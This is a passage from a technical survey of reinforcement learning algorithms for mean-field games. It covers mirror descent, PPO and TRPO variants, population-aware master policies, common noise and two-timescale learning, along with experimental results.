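Laurière and colleagues ran D-MOMD on the same five games as D-AFP:

| Game | Size | Time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 2 states | 50 |
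| Staying near the population average | 100 positions | 10 |
| Spreading through four rooms | 10 × 10 grid | 40 |
| Reaching a target in a crowded maze | 20 × 20 grid | 100 |
| Three populations chasing one another | 5 × 5 grid | 10 |

D-MOMD's exploitability fell faster than D-AFP's in all five games. D-MOMD also outperformed the same three baselines. One of them, policy iteration, evaluates the current policy as mirror descent does, but then switches entirely to the actions with the highest values.

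The second game had a reference solution from tabular mirror descent, with an exploitability of about 10⁻¹², and the population distribution that D-MOMD learned moved steadily closer to it. The convergence proof does not cover the epidemic game, because the risk of infection there depends on the population, but D-MOMD still reduced exploitability.

In the four-room game, a linear function used instead of the neural network could not represent the policy well, so the difficulty of adding networks arises even on a small grid. The published curves show each method's best result after a search over its settings. A first attempt on a new game, without such a search, may go worse.

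### Limiting the change with PPO

Mirror descent computes a policy from Q-values. PPO trains the policy network directly and already discourages large changes, which makes it a natural alternative. For each sampled action, it uses the ratio ρ of the action's new probability to its old one, and an estimate Â of the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average. It maximises the average of

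min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. If an action has a positive advantage, the objective stops increasing once its probability has grown by a factor of 1 + ε.

This limits a single update, but many updates against the same mean field can still move the policy all the way to a best response. *Regularization of the policy updates for stabilizing Mean Field Games* (Algumaei, Solozabal and colleagues, 2023) therefore averages two such terms. One compares the new policy with the policy before the latest update, as usual, and the other compares it with the policy from the previous iteration, which generated the current mean field. In the four-room game, the limit ε was 0.2 for the first term and 0.01 for the second. With a limit of 0.01 in the two-place game, the second term would stop rewarding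 a move towards B once its probability had risen from 40% to 40.4%. The first term can still raise that probability further, so 40.4% is not a strict limit.

Both terms were necessary in the maze. With only the second, exploitability stayed high throughout training. More weight on the first sped up convergence but brought back oscillations, because the agent learned a much better policy than the population's and the population then adopted it. Limiting policy change between iterations to 0.2 gave erratic results, while a limit of 0.001 gave smooth but slow progress.

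Algumaei and colleagues compared their method, MF-PPO, with D-MOMD and D-AFP on the maze and on a four-room game in which agents head for a target. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of exploitability over five runs, and the average computing time:

| Method | Four rooms | Time | Maze | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF-PPO | 15.8 ± 2.0 | 34 min | 93.6 ± 38.1 | 5 h 36 min |
| D-MOMD | 64.4 ± 24.8 | 3 h 48 min | 153.8 ± 93.1 | 7 h 35 min |
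| D-AFP | 127.4 ± 15.2 | 8 h 35 min | 929.5 ± 46.4 | 9 h 45 min |

These results support the earlier finding that D-MOMD outperforms D-AFP. MF-PPO has a clear advantage in the four-room game, but in the maze its gap with D-MOMD is small compared with the variation between runs, so five runs are too few to tell which is better. The researchers suggest that learning the policy directly helped, but their experiments do not isolate this effect. They computed the mean field from known transitions, and they leave a mathematical analysis of MF-PPO to future work.

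### Guarantees for trust-region methods

TRPO, PPO's forerunner, also limits policy changes, and its tabular form is easier to analyse. *Finite-Sample Convergence Bounds for Trust Region Policy Optimization in Mean-Field Games* (Ocello, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2025) studies it in stationary games with entropy regularisation. The paper's algorithm, MF-TRPO, has two loops. The inner loop holds the mean field fixed and improves the policy through repeated softmax updates, much like those of mirror descent. The outer loop then moves the mean field only part of the way towards the distribution that the new policy produces.

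The partial move allows them to weaken the contraction condition. Let Φ(μ) be the population distribution after M time steps when everyone starts from μ and follows the regularised best response to μ. For some M, there must be a constant C below 1 such that, for any two mean fields μ and ν,

Σₓ (μ(x) − ν(x)) (Φ(μ)(x) − Φ(ν)(x)) ≤ C Σₓ (μ(x) − ν(x))²

This condition allows the population to overreact, as long as it reacts in the opposite direction to the change in the crowd. In the two-place game, a larger crowd at A always makes fewer people choose A, so the left side is never positive and the condition holds at every temperature. At η = 0.25, where the plain softmax iteration cycled, when 60% of people are at A, the response sends 31% there. Moving the population a third of the way towards that response puts 50.3% at A, which is almost the equilibrium.

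The proof also assumes that rewards and transitions change smoothly with the mean field, and that the population settles into a unique long-run distribution under any fixed policy. With exact calculations, one part of the error falls exponentially with the total size of the outer steps, and the rest shrinks as the inner loop runs longer.

A model-free version estimates everything from samples, assuming that the learner can restart from a distribution that covers all the relevant states and can choose the mean field for each simulated step. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs at most on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples to reach an exploitability of ε in the regularised game, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 64. Because of sampling errors, the guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all those in the inner loop, which brings back some of the averaging that mirror descent avoids.

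The experiment used a five-by-five grid with three walls, where agents start in one corner and prefer to be near the opposite corner without crowding together. Exploitability levelled off after a few iterations at both temperatures tested, 0.05 and 0.3, and the agents spread out around the target. Ocello and colleagues leave continuous state spaces to future work, and their guarantees do not cover the neural networks used in D-MOMD and MF-PPO.

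## When should a policy observe the population?

The policies that D-AFP and D-MOMD learn take only the agent's own state and the time step as inputs. That is enough if the population starts from a known μ₀ and there is no common noise, because the time step then determines the mean field. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Laurière and colleagues, 2024) describes such a policy as depending on the population implicitly, through time.

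A policy that depends only on position and time step generally works for only one starting distribution. *Generalization in Mean Field Games by Learning Master Policies* (Perrin, Laurière and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of people who want to spread out along a line. Someone at the centre should go right if the crowd started on the left, and left if it started on the right, but the policy can't distinguish the two cases because the position and time step are the same. In an evacuation, a plan made for the wrong starting distribution could cause dangerous congestion.

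Common noise, such as the gust of wind on the beach, causes the same difficulty during an episode. Wibault and colleagues conclude that a policy needs to observe the mean field only in these two cases.

### The cost of not looking

A variant of the two-place game shows how much reward a population-blind policy can lose. Suppose 40% of people are at one of the two places and cannot leave, and the other 60% choose where to go. As before, each person's reward is minus the share of people at their place.

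If the settled people are at A, an even split requires 10% of the population to join them and 50% to go to B, so each chooser picks A with probability 1/6. If the settled people are at B, that probability is 5/6. A blind policy has to use the same probability in both cases. When the two cases are equally likely, the best value is 1/2, which puts 70% of people at the place where the others had settled. Choosers then get −0.5 on average, while someone who could see the crowd would go to the emptier place and get −0.3. The exploitability is 0.2, and more training cannot reduce it.

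A single policy that observes the population can solve every case. If a share s of the population has settled at A and the rest of the 40% at B, each chooser should pick A with probability (0.5 − s)/0.6. This is a master policy, which takes the current mean field as input and is an equilibrium policy from any starting distribution. Perrin and colleagues named it after Lions's master equation, which describes an agent's value as a function of its own state and the mean field.

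The figure of 0.2 applies only if the deviating agent can see the crowd. If nobody can, choosing each place with probability 1/2 is an equilibrium, because both places are equally crowded on average.

### Replacing time with the mean field

Perrin and colleagues study games with an infinite horizon and no common noise. In such a game, an agent's future rewards depend on the time step only through the mean fields still to come. If there is only one equilibrium flow from each starting point, the current mean field determines all the later ones, so μ can take the place of time. The Bellman equation becomes

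Q(x, μ, a) = r(x, a, μ) + γ Σ p(x′ | x, a, μ) max Q(x′, μ′, a′)

where μ′ is the next mean field. If we treat the pair (x, μ) as the state, the rules no longer change from one time step to the next, and a standard DQN can solve the problem.

Letting the policy observe the mean field μ removes non-stationarity within an episode but not across training. The next mean field μ′ depends on what the population does, so the transition from μ to μ′ changes whenever the population updates its policy. The algorithm therefore still needs averaging or limited policy changes to converge.

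In a finite-horizon game, the policy needs the time step as an input as well as μ. For example, an agent with two steps left cannot cross a large room, even if the far side is empty.

Perrin and colleagues prove that a master policy exists if every starting distribution has exactly one equilibrium flow. At each distribution μ, their policy uses the first step of the equilibrium that starts from μ. Once the population has moved to μ₁, the policy switches to the first step of the equilibrium that starts from μ₁. The rest of the original equilibrium is also an equilibrium from μ₁, and since the flow from μ₁ is unique, both equilibria move the population the same way.

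This construction can fail when the equilibrium is not unique. On the beach with two bars where people enjoy company, it might send everybody towards the left bar at one step and towards the right bar at the next. Each move is the first step of some equilibrium, but the sequence is not an equilibrium.

The drawback of a master policy is its much larger input. There are 8,008 ways to distribute the population in steps of 10% on a beach with seven positions, and about 4 × 10¹⁷ on a 16 × 16 grid. No algorithm can train on all of these distributions, so the network has to generalise from a few.

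### Master policies from fictitious play

The algorithm of Perrin and colleagues, Master Fictitious Play, works with a small training set of starting distributions and keeps an average flow for each. Every iteration has three steps:

1. train one DQN, which observes x and μ, as a best response to all the average flows;
2. simulate many agents who follow the new policy from each starting distribution;
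3. add the resulting flows to the averages.

The algorithm does not finish fictitious play for one starting distribution before moving to the next, because that order risks catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it has learned when it trains on something new.

A proof for the idealised continuous version shows that exploitability, averaged over the training distributions, falls in proportion to 1/t. This rate and the monotonicity condition it requires are the same as in ordinary fictitious play. The proof does not cover starting distributions outside the training set, for which the only evidence is experimental.

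The first experiment used a corridor with 32 positions, where people prefer empty places and receive a small penalty for moving. The training set consisted of four bell curves with the same width and different centres, which together covered the corridor. Training also included the distributions that the population passed through as it spread out. The test set contained bell curves with new centres and various widths, as well as random distributions, which the researchers made by drawing a number between 0 and 1 for each position and rescaling the numbers to sum to 1.

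The experiments compared the master policy with exact equilibrium policies for single starting distributions, a random policy, and two policies that did not observe the population but were trained on several starting distributions. One of these two came from the same algorithm as the master policy, with the population input removed. The master policy also performed well on starting distributions it had not seen in training.

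The random distributions are a weak test, however, because a random policy also did well on them, as did exact policies computed for other random distributions. Random distributions spread people along the whole corridor, so there is no large crowd to escape. The new bell curves are a more informative test.

The second experiment modelled a beach bar on a 16 × 16 grid. A network that received the 256 shares as a plain list did not learn a good policy, probably because a list does not show which cells are neighbours. The experiment therefore used a convolutional network, which is designed to detect spatial patterns, and gave it the distribution as an image. The resulting policy outperformed the random, specialised and blind policies. One of the blind policies had the same training but no population input, so the variety of starting distributions alone cannot explain the result.

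Like Flock'n RL, the method has to store a growing collection of networks. After K iterations, the solution is a population of K equal groups, each following its own network and reacting to the population as a whole.

### Master online mirror descent

In 2024, Wu and colleagues replaced fictitious play with mirror descent, which produces a single network. Their algorithm, Master OMD (M-OMD), extends D-MOMD to policies that observe the population. The Q-network estimates the value of each action from the time step, the agent's state and a histogram of the population. The time step is one-hot encoded because fractional time steps have no meaning.

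Write s = (t, x, μ) for the combined input and s′ for the next one. Training moves the network's estimate Q̃(s, a) towards the target

r + τ ln π_old(a | s) + γ Σ π′(a′ | s′) [Q̃′(s′, a′) − τ ln π_old(a′ | s′)]

Here π_old is the policy from the previous iteration, Q̃′ is the target network, and π′ is the softmax policy computed from Q̃′. As in D-MOMD, the logarithms replace the sum of all earlier Q-functions.

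Each iteration of M-OMD generates one mean-field flow per starting distribution. A network trained on these flows one after another could forget the first by the time it reached the last, so M-OMD collects samples from all the flows in one replay buffer and draws mixed batches from it. In the four-room game, buffers that were too small made the network forget some starting distributions and perform poorly.

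The algorithm empties the buffer at the start of the next iteration. Wu and colleagues explain that it no longer needs the old samples, because the previous policy already contains the information from earlier Q-functions, and that keeping them would slow learning. The old samples would also be partly wrong, because each stored next mean field came from a policy that the population no longer follows. The stored reward r(x, a, μ) stays correct, since μ is part of the sample.

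A follow-up paper in 2025 added common noise and brought the number of test problems to seven, if we count the one- and two-dimensional beaches separately:

- spreading out through one room, on an 11 × 11 grid;
- spreading out through four connected rooms, on a grid of the same size;
- a beach bar on an 11 × 11 grid;
- a beach bar with 11 positions that closes at step 20;
- a beach bar with 11 positions that may close halfway through, at random;
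- a linear-quadratic game in which people try to stay near the population average;
- the same game with random waves that push everybody in one direction.

When the population always started from the same distribution, all the methods did well in the two exploration games. When it could start from any of five, the blind methods failed to converge there. The table gives the exploitability after 200 iterations on starting distributions that the researchers had kept out of training. It covers the four problems from the 2024 paper, which have no common noise:

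| Game | Blind fictitious play | Master Fictitious Play | D-MOMD | M-OMD without μ | M-OMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One room | 135.3 | 84.8 | 175.9 | 163.4 | 78.2 |
| Four rooms | 146.5 | 72.7 | 166.8 | 159.7 | 60.0 |
| Beach bar | 83.2 | 40.1 | 80.8 | 61.7 | 22.1 |
| Linear-quadratic | 0 | 22.8 | 0 | 0 | 8.2 |

The last two columns differ only in whether the network observes the population. Observing it more than halved exploitability in the first three games but made the result worse in the linear-quadratic one. Wu and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium there hardly depends on the starting distribution. Moving carries little penalty, so everyone can go to the same agreed spot wherever they start. A policy can learn this without observing the population, so the extra input only gives the network more to learn.

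M-OMD's exploitability was considerably higher on the test distributions than on the training ones, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting and too few training distributions. They also trained on 30 distributions, of which ten start from fixed points, ten are bell curves and ten are random. A network with 64 units per layer then had difficulty converging, but M-OMD worked with 256 units per layer and again outperformed Master Fictitious Play.

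Another test added agents in the middle of an episode, while 500 agents were spreading out. The crowd still ended up evenly spread when 200 newcomers joined, but not when 2,500 did. The newcomers had little time left, and the network had been trained only on populations spreading out from a single area, with no second crowd appearing midway.

### Policies for common noise

Observing the population may not be enough when there is common noise. When a beach bar might close, people are in the same places at that moment whether it closes or not, so they must observe the shock to know whether to leave. In their 2025 version, Wu and colleagues therefore also give the network the history of shocks. The input has a fixed length, with zeros in place of shocks that have not yet happened. This avoids a separate table of policies for every possible history.

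In the linear-quadratic game with common noise, the fictitious-play and mirror-descent methods all converged at about the same rate. Wu and colleagues think this is because the noise moves all the agents along a similar path, which they can use as a reference point. The agents mostly moved with the noise instead of spending effort to resist it. Wu and colleagues leave a convergence proof for M-OMD to future work.

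*Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. A learner watches a population of experts at equilibrium and tries to copy them without knowing their rewards. Lambrecht and Laurière trained one version of the learner that observes the mean field and one that does not.

The experiments used three games. In the first, people choose between two states and dislike crowds, but random shocks sometimes override their choices. The second is set on a beach with 20 positions and a bar. A shock can move everyone at a given position together, and the bar loses its appeal once more than 10% of people are there. In the third, people choose between two night clubs and enjoy company, but the music stops if a club gets too full.

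For the two larger games, the expert policy was computed by fictitious play. One network was then trained to reproduce the average flow of all the past policies under the same shocks, which gave a single policy instead of a collection.

The copy that observed the population did better in every setting tested, with five runs each, although its advantage in reward was less clear in the night-club game. The copy that did not observe the population learned only the experts' average behaviour. In the beach game, for example, it acted the same whether or not the bar was crowded.

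Observing the population also creates a new way for errors to grow. If everyone adopts a slightly inaccurate copy, the crowd shifts a little, people react to the shifted crowd, and their reaction can shift it further. When the copy imitates the experts' individual choices, Lambrecht and Laurière bound its exploitability by an expression that contains

(1 + L_P + L_E)ᴴ

where H is the number of steps, L_P measures how strongly the transitions react to the mean field, and L_E how strongly the policy does. If L_P + L_E is only 0.1, this factor is about 117 after 50 steps. The actual error may be much smaller, since this is an upper bound. If the copy instead learns to match the experts' overall distribution of states and actions, the bound grows only as H².

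### Agents who see only prices

In many applications, nobody can observe the whole population. A household deciding how much to save sees wages and interest rates but not everyone else's wealth. Its income depends on others only through these prices, but it may still need to take the distribution of wealth into account.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics*, explain that a policy that observes only current prices incurs some loss, because those prices do not contain all the information that helps to predict future ones. Two economies may have the same average wealth, and therefore the same interest rate, but distribute that wealth differently. If rich and poor households save different proportions of their income, the two economies will soon differ in average wealth and interest rate as well. A fully rational household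 would therefore forecast prices by forecasting the entire distribution.

Their method lets each household's policy depend only on its own state and current prices, or on a short price history. The result is a restricted perceptions equilibrium, in which households' expectations are consistent with how prices behave, given the little they observe. A household that could observe more might still do better, like the person who could see the crowd in the two-place game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* contrasts this approach with an earlier method that gave a neural network the full distribution.

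Yang and colleagues tested the method on three models of an economy. Two are hard to solve with traditional methods, and these took about 75 seconds and three minutes on one graphics processor. The easiest was the Krusell–Smith model, a standard model in which households differ in wealth and income and face shared productivity shocks. It took about 55 seconds, and the economy's path closely matched solutions from deep learning methods that assume fully rational households. Adding past prices to the policy's input made little difference, so in this model current prices seem to contain most of what households need to know.

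### Adding a shared memory

Past signals can help where current ones are less informative. For example, it takes two reports of a crowd's average position to show which way the crowd is moving. Wibault and colleagues extended the price-based method to policies with memory and called the result Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient (RSPG).

Memory makes the population much harder to track. If people act on their full personal histories, two people at the same position may behave differently, so the algorithm has to track the distribution over histories instead of positions. With 100 positions and 11 actions, there can be 121 million histories after two steps.

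RSPG avoids this by restricting memory to public signals, which are the same for all agents. A recurrent network updates one shared summary of the past with each new signal. The policy combines this summary with the agent's current state, so the algorithm only has to track how many agents are in each state.

This assumes that an agent's private past contains no further information about the population or the shocks. Wibault and colleagues give a counterexample. Half the population is in each of two states, and a hidden coin toss determines whether everybody stays put or everybody switches at each step. The distribution is the same either way, so observing it doesn't reveal the toss, but an agent that remembers its own previous state can infer the result. If a correct guess has a reward of 1, an agent with this memory gets 1, and an agent without it gets 1/2 on average. The researchers expect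 private memories to matter less in applications such as financial markets, where past prices are public.

The other main idea in RSPG is to calculate exactly what happens to individuals while sampling the common noise. An exact calculation of everything would have to cover every possible sequence of shocks. Purely model-free learning follows simulated individuals, so its estimates also contain the random luck of each one. Each RSPG iteration works as follows:

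1. sample several sequences of shocks;
2. for each sequence, update the shared memory step by step and use the known transition probabilities to move the whole population exactly;
3. work backwards from the last step to compute the expected return from every state;
4. adjust the networks' weights to increase the average return at the start.

In the last step, the algorithm treats the mean-field flow as fixed, because one agent's choices do not affect it. If the algorithm also accounted for the policy's effect on the flow, it would solve the planner's problem of cooperative mean-field control. The next iteration generates a new flow with the updated policy, so the algorithm avoids a long search for a best response between population updates.

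### What the agents learned

Wibault and colleagues tested RSPG on three games with common noise, using their own software library, MFAX:

| Game | Individual states | Steps | Public signals | Common noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic | 100 positions | 30 | Average position | Pushes everybody one way, then back |
| Beach bar | 100 positions | 30 | Average position, location of the bar, whether it is open | The bar may close halfway through |
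| Krusell–Smith economy | 1,000 combinations of wealth and income | 128 | Interest rate and wage | Productivity |

The experiments compared RSPG with its memoryless version, SPG, and with three model-free methods: M-OMD, PPO and PPO with memory. Each method ran with ten random seeds. RSPG had the lowest or second-lowest exploitability in every game. SPG matched RSPG in the economy game, where prices reveal a lot, but all the memoryless methods did poorly in the other two games.

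RSPG and SPG converged about ten times faster than the model-free methods in computing time. Poor tuning of those methods probably doesn't explain the gap, since the researchers tried 243 configurations for M-OMD and 81 for each version of PPO, but only three each for RSPG and SPG. Part of the speedup comes from not having to simulate individual agents between population updates.

The exploitability figures are upper bounds because the deviating agent can see everything, including the full distribution, whereas the learned policies depend only on public signals. Blind choosers in the two-place game would score 0.2 on this measure even though they are at an equilibrium given what they can see.

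The policies with memory also learned to anticipate events. On the beach, the penalty for standing right next to the bar begins one step before people can see that it has closed, so anyone who waits to see the closure moves too late. With RSPG and the recurrent version of PPO, but not with the memoryless methods, people moved away just before the possible closing time and came back if the bar stayed open.

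In the economy, each household chooses what proportion of its resources to consume, and the rest becomes its wealth at the next step. Households learned to spend their wealth shortly before the last step. As average wealth fell, interest rates rose and wages dropped. SPG did not produce this behaviour, yet its exploitability was similar. Discounting probably explains much of the similarity. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward at the last of the 128 steps counts for only about 0.15% as much as one at the first, so behaviour near the end barely affects exploitability.

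Wibault and colleagues did not give any of the policies the time step, so the memory also had to track time. Leaving a bar before closing time and spending before the end both depend on knowing the time. The experiments do not show how much of RSPG's advantage comes from inferring the state of the population and how much from counting steps. Testing a memoryless policy with the time step as an input would have separated the two.

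RSPG requires a known model of how agents move between states, and few enough states to compute every transition. Model-free methods remain the alternative when the dynamics are unknown, the state space is very large, or agents at different positions observe different things. For example, agents who see only their neighbours may have to estimate the mean field.

RSPG also has no convergence proof, although training was stable in all the experiments. Most existing proofs assume that agents observe everything relevant and that the game is monotone, which does not hold in these applications. *Partially Observed Mean Field Games Without Perfect Recall* (2026) gives conditions for optimal behaviour and for the existence of equilibria when agents see only part of the situation and forget some of what they have seen. However, it is set in continuous time and does not include a learning algorithm.

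## Can the policy and the population estimate be updated together?

The methods so far mostly hold the population fixed, train a policy against it, and then update the population. The alternative is to update both at every step but at very different speeds.

In a stationary game, where the solution contains a single mean field, the two updates are

μₖ₊₁ = μₖ + ρ^μ (M(Qₖ, μₖ) − μₖ)

Qₖ₊₁ = Qₖ + ρ^Q (B(Qₖ, μₖ) − Qₖ)

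M(Q, μ) is the population one time step after μ if every agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. B(Q, μ) is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with the mean field fixed at μ. The learning rates ρ^μ and ρ^Q set how far each estimate moves towards its target.

Suppose ρ^Q = 0.1 and ρ^μ = 0.001 in a one-shot game. After 50 updates, an error in the Q-values has shrunk by more than 99%, while the population estimate has moved less than 5% of the way to its target. The Q-values therefore stay close to the correct values for the current population, almost as if the population were fixed. If the rates are swapped, the Q-values change little while the population estimate converges to the distribution that the current policy produces.

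The ratio of the learning rates can overstate how much faster Q learns than the population estimate. In a game with several steps, the error in Q may shrink slowly because the target for Q contains estimated future values. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ρ^Q = 0.1, it may shrink by only 0.1% per update, which is no faster than the population estimate moves at ρ^μ = 0.001. Vivek Borkar's 1997 convergence theory avoids this problem by letting the ratio of the slow rate to the fast one go to zero during training.

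A slow population update resembles the averaging step of fictitious play. In the two-place game, they are the same if the Q-values are exact and ρ^μ = 1/k, since both move a share 1/k of the estimated population to whichever place is currently better.

Jayakumar Subramanian and Aditya Mahajan used a two-timescale scheme for games with finitely many states and actions in *Reinforcement Learning in Stationary Mean-Field Games* (2019). They had a separate gradient-based algorithm for cooperative mean-field control. Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière's *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems* (2020) proposed a single algorithm for both problems.

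### One algorithm for the game and the planner

In one algorithm that updates Q-values and a population estimate together, updating the estimate more slowly than the Q-values leads to the equilibrium of the game, while updating it faster leads to the cooperative optimum. In the game, a selfish agent takes the population as given. A slow estimate reproduces this because it barely changes while the agent compares actions. In the cooperative problem, a planner has to judge each policy together with the population it produces. A fast estimate makes this possible because it has already adjusted to the current policy by the time the Q-values change noticeably.

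The researchers tested this on a linear-quadratic problem. An agent moves along a line at a speed a of its choice, with random nudges, and pays costs at the rate

½a² + 0.25(x − 1.5m)² + 0.5(x − 0.6)² + 5m²

where m is the population's average position. The agent prefers to move slowly, to be near 1.5 times the average, and to be near 0.6. The last term penalises everybody when the average is far from zero.

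A single agent cannot change m, so the last term does not affect behaviour in the game. The best response to a given m leads to a long-run average position of 0.5m + 0.4, so the equilibrium is m = 0.8. For a planner, who can change m, the heavy penalty lowers the optimal average to about 0.05.

The algorithm does not observe a population. It estimates μ from the positions of one simulated agent:

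μ ← μ + ρ^μ (δ(X) − μ)

Here δ(X) is the distribution that puts the whole population at the agent's current position X. Consecutive positions are very similar, so the algorithm keeps a separate estimate for each step of the episode and updates each estimate once per episode.

The researchers divided positions and speeds into intervals of 0.1 and ran 80,000 episodes of 2,000 steps. For the game, ρ^μ fell roughly as 1/k^0.85, where k is the number of episodes, and ρ^Q as 1/n^0.55, where n is the number of visits to the state–action pair. For the planner's problem, the exponents were 0.15 for ρ^μ and 0.65 for ρ^Q. The learned policies and distributions, averaged over ten runs, approximated the exact solution of each problem.

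The cooperative results were noisier, and the estimated average position kept oscillating. The usual theory requires the learning rates to have an infinite sum, so that an estimate can move as far as it needs to, and their squares to have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. Rates of the form 1/k^ω meet both conditions only if ω is above 1/2 and at most 1, which excludes the 0.15 used for ρ^μ. In the last episode ρ^μ was still about 0.18. At that rate, even with independent samples, an estimate of a 35% share would typically be off by 15 percentage points. Averaging over the last 10,000 episodes reduced the noise.

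The algorithm stops when μ and Q change little between episodes. This test is unreliable when the learning rates are small, because the estimates then change little even if they haven't converged. By the end of the game experiment, ρ^μ was about 0.00007, so a new observation could change each share by at most 0.007 percentage points.

### Why speed alone does not produce cooperation

The two updates at the start of this section stop changing Q and μ only if M(Q, μ) = μ and B(Q, μ) = Q. These are the two conditions for a mean-field Nash equilibrium, so the updates can settle only at an equilibrium, whatever the learning rates. In the linear-quadratic problem, if the population were at the planner's average of 0.05, an agent would aim for an average of about 0.43, so the policy would keep changing.

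Angiuli and colleagues therefore redefined the Q-function for the cooperative problem. They evaluate action a in state x using the population that would result if everyone took action a whenever they were in state x and followed the current policy elsewhere. In the beach example, they would evaluate stepping right from position 2 as if everyone at position 2 always stepped right.

In *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control*, Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues (2023) found that this definition requires the cooperative algorithm to store a separate distribution for every state–action pair, which makes 21 for the seven-position beach. They therefore wrote two algorithms instead of one. The game version follows a single agent and keeps a single distribution. The cooperative version simulates one agent per pair, each with its own population. A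 real agent could not gather this experience because it lives in only one population.

The 2020 experiment approximated the planner's solution without these extra distributions. This may be partly because, at a fast learning rate, the agent's own position always made up at least 18% of the crowd estimate, so its choices changed the crowd it faced. In the game experiment, that share fell to 0.007%.

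The 2023 proofs first cover exact updates of all Q-values at once, then the same updates estimated from random samples, and finally updates to only the state-action pair the agent has just visited. The proofs require a policy that varies smoothly with the Q-values, so the algorithms use softmax. As with the earlier softmax methods, this smoothing affects how close the result is to the true solution.

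These results are about the limit of infinitely many steps. An, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?*, instead study constant learning rates with any ratio between them. They illustrate the effect of these rates with an artificial pair of equations in which Q and μ are single numbers. The equations have two stable rest points, (Q, μ) = (1, 0) and (Q, μ) = (1/2, 1/2). In simulations with ρ^Q = 1 and ρ^μ = 0.001, Q and μ converged to the first from various initial values. With the rates swapped, they converged to the second.

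The relative speed of the two updates can therefore determine which of several rest points they reach, which could matter in a game with several equilibria. But it cannot make the planner's optimum a rest point if the updates use only one distribution.

An and colleagues also prove a convergence rate for exact updates. Their error measure combines the distance from the Q-values to the nearest rest point with the distance from μ to the distribution that the current Q-values would produce. If the constants in the bound are favourable, this error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor proportional to ρ^Q.

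The assumptions are demanding. More than half of the probability distribution over an agent's next state must be the same for every current state. The transition probabilities must also vary smoothly with the Q-values, but the policy always picks the best action, so even a small change in the Q-values can make it jump. These jumps are also what made the contraction condition so restrictive for finite games.

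### Actor-critic methods for continuous spaces

A table of population shares is impractical when positions are continuous. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Infinite Horizon Mean Field Problems in Continuous Spaces* (2023), Andrea Angiuli, Jean-Pierre Fouque, Ruimeng Hu and Alan Raydan used an actor-critic version of the two-timescale method that represents the population by its score function, the gradient of the logarithm of the density. The score points towards more crowded places. For a bell curve with mean 0.8 and variance 0.05, the score at x is (0.8 − x)/0.05.

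A network that learns a score does not have to ensure that the total probability is 1, because a constant factor in the density disappears from the gradient of the log-density. However, unlike a normalising flow, a score does not directly give the density at a point, which is needed to compute a reward for avoiding local crowds.

Fouque, Laurière and Zhang (2025), in *Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control*, replaced the score with a weighted list of the agent's past positions. They note that scores may become intractable in the cooperative case, and that rewards often depend on the population only through its average, which is easy to update directly. Each step of their game algorithm works as follows:

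1. the actor outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve, and the agent draws an action from it;
2. the environment returns a reward r and a next state x′, both based on the current population estimate;
3. the algorithm adds x′ to the list with weight ρ^μ and scales down the older weights;
4. the critic, which estimates the expected return V(x) from each state, computes the error e = r + γV(x′) − V(x) and adjusts its weights to reduce e²;
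5. the actor makes the chosen action more likely if e is positive, meaning that it turned out better than expected, and less likely if e is negative.

The algorithm now updates its three components at different speeds. For the game, the critic updates fastest, then the actor, then the population estimate. For the planner's cooperative problem, the population estimate updates fastest, then the critic, then the actor. The cooperative version also divides states and actions into bins and gives each bin its own critic and distribution, for the same reason that the finite version needs one distribution per state–action pair.

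The researchers reused the linear-quadratic benchmark from the 2023 deep learning paper. It has the same form as the earlier problem, but the coefficient of m² is 1 instead of 5. This leaves the equilibrium average at 0.8 and raises the planner's to about 0.19. The table gives the range of errors over four choices of the actor's and critic's learning rates:

| Average absolute error | Game | Planner's problem |
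|---|---|---|
| Population average | 0.028–0.036 | 0.044–0.053 |
| Action | 0.045–0.050 | 0.057–0.075 |
| Value | 0.046–0.058 | 0.049–0.065 |

The errors in the average are small compared with the 0.61 gap between the two solutions, so the method clearly distinguishes the two problems. But an error of 0.05 is about a quarter of the planner's average.

In a two-dimensional version, the learned populations lay where the theory predicts. With 36 bins, the cooperative algorithm identified the population much better than the 2023 method did. The learned policies were less accurate in places agents rarely visit.

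The convergence proof covers a simpler algorithm than the one used in the experiments. The simpler algorithm's critic is a weighted sum of fixed features instead of a neural network. For the game, the proof assumes that the actor and critic have a unique stable solution against every fixed population, and that the slow population process always converges to a unique stable rest point. These assumptions exclude games with several stable equilibria and rule out most of the cycling that makes these games hard to solve.

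Fouque and colleagues extend the method to competing groups whose members cooperate. The algorithm updates its estimate of the agent's own group quickly and its estimate of the whole population slowly, so the agent accounts for its group's reaction but treats the other groups as given.

### When the average moves during an episode

All these algorithms look for a mean field that stays constant over time, as does the actor-critic method that Zuyue Fu and colleagues proposed in 2019 for linear-quadratic games. Uz Zaman and colleagues removed this restriction for the infinite-horizon game that penalizes agents for their distance from an average that changes over time.

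In that game, the best action at time t depends on the agent's own state and on the sum

C z̄ₜ₊₁ + HC z̄ₜ₊₂ + H²C z̄ₜ₊₃ + ...

where z̄ₜ is the average at time t, C sets the cost of being far from it, and H makes more distant steps count less. Writing λₜ for minus the sum that starts at z̄ₜ gives the equation

λₜ = Hλₜ₊₁ − C z̄ₜ

Each value requires the next one, so the equation runs backwards in time.

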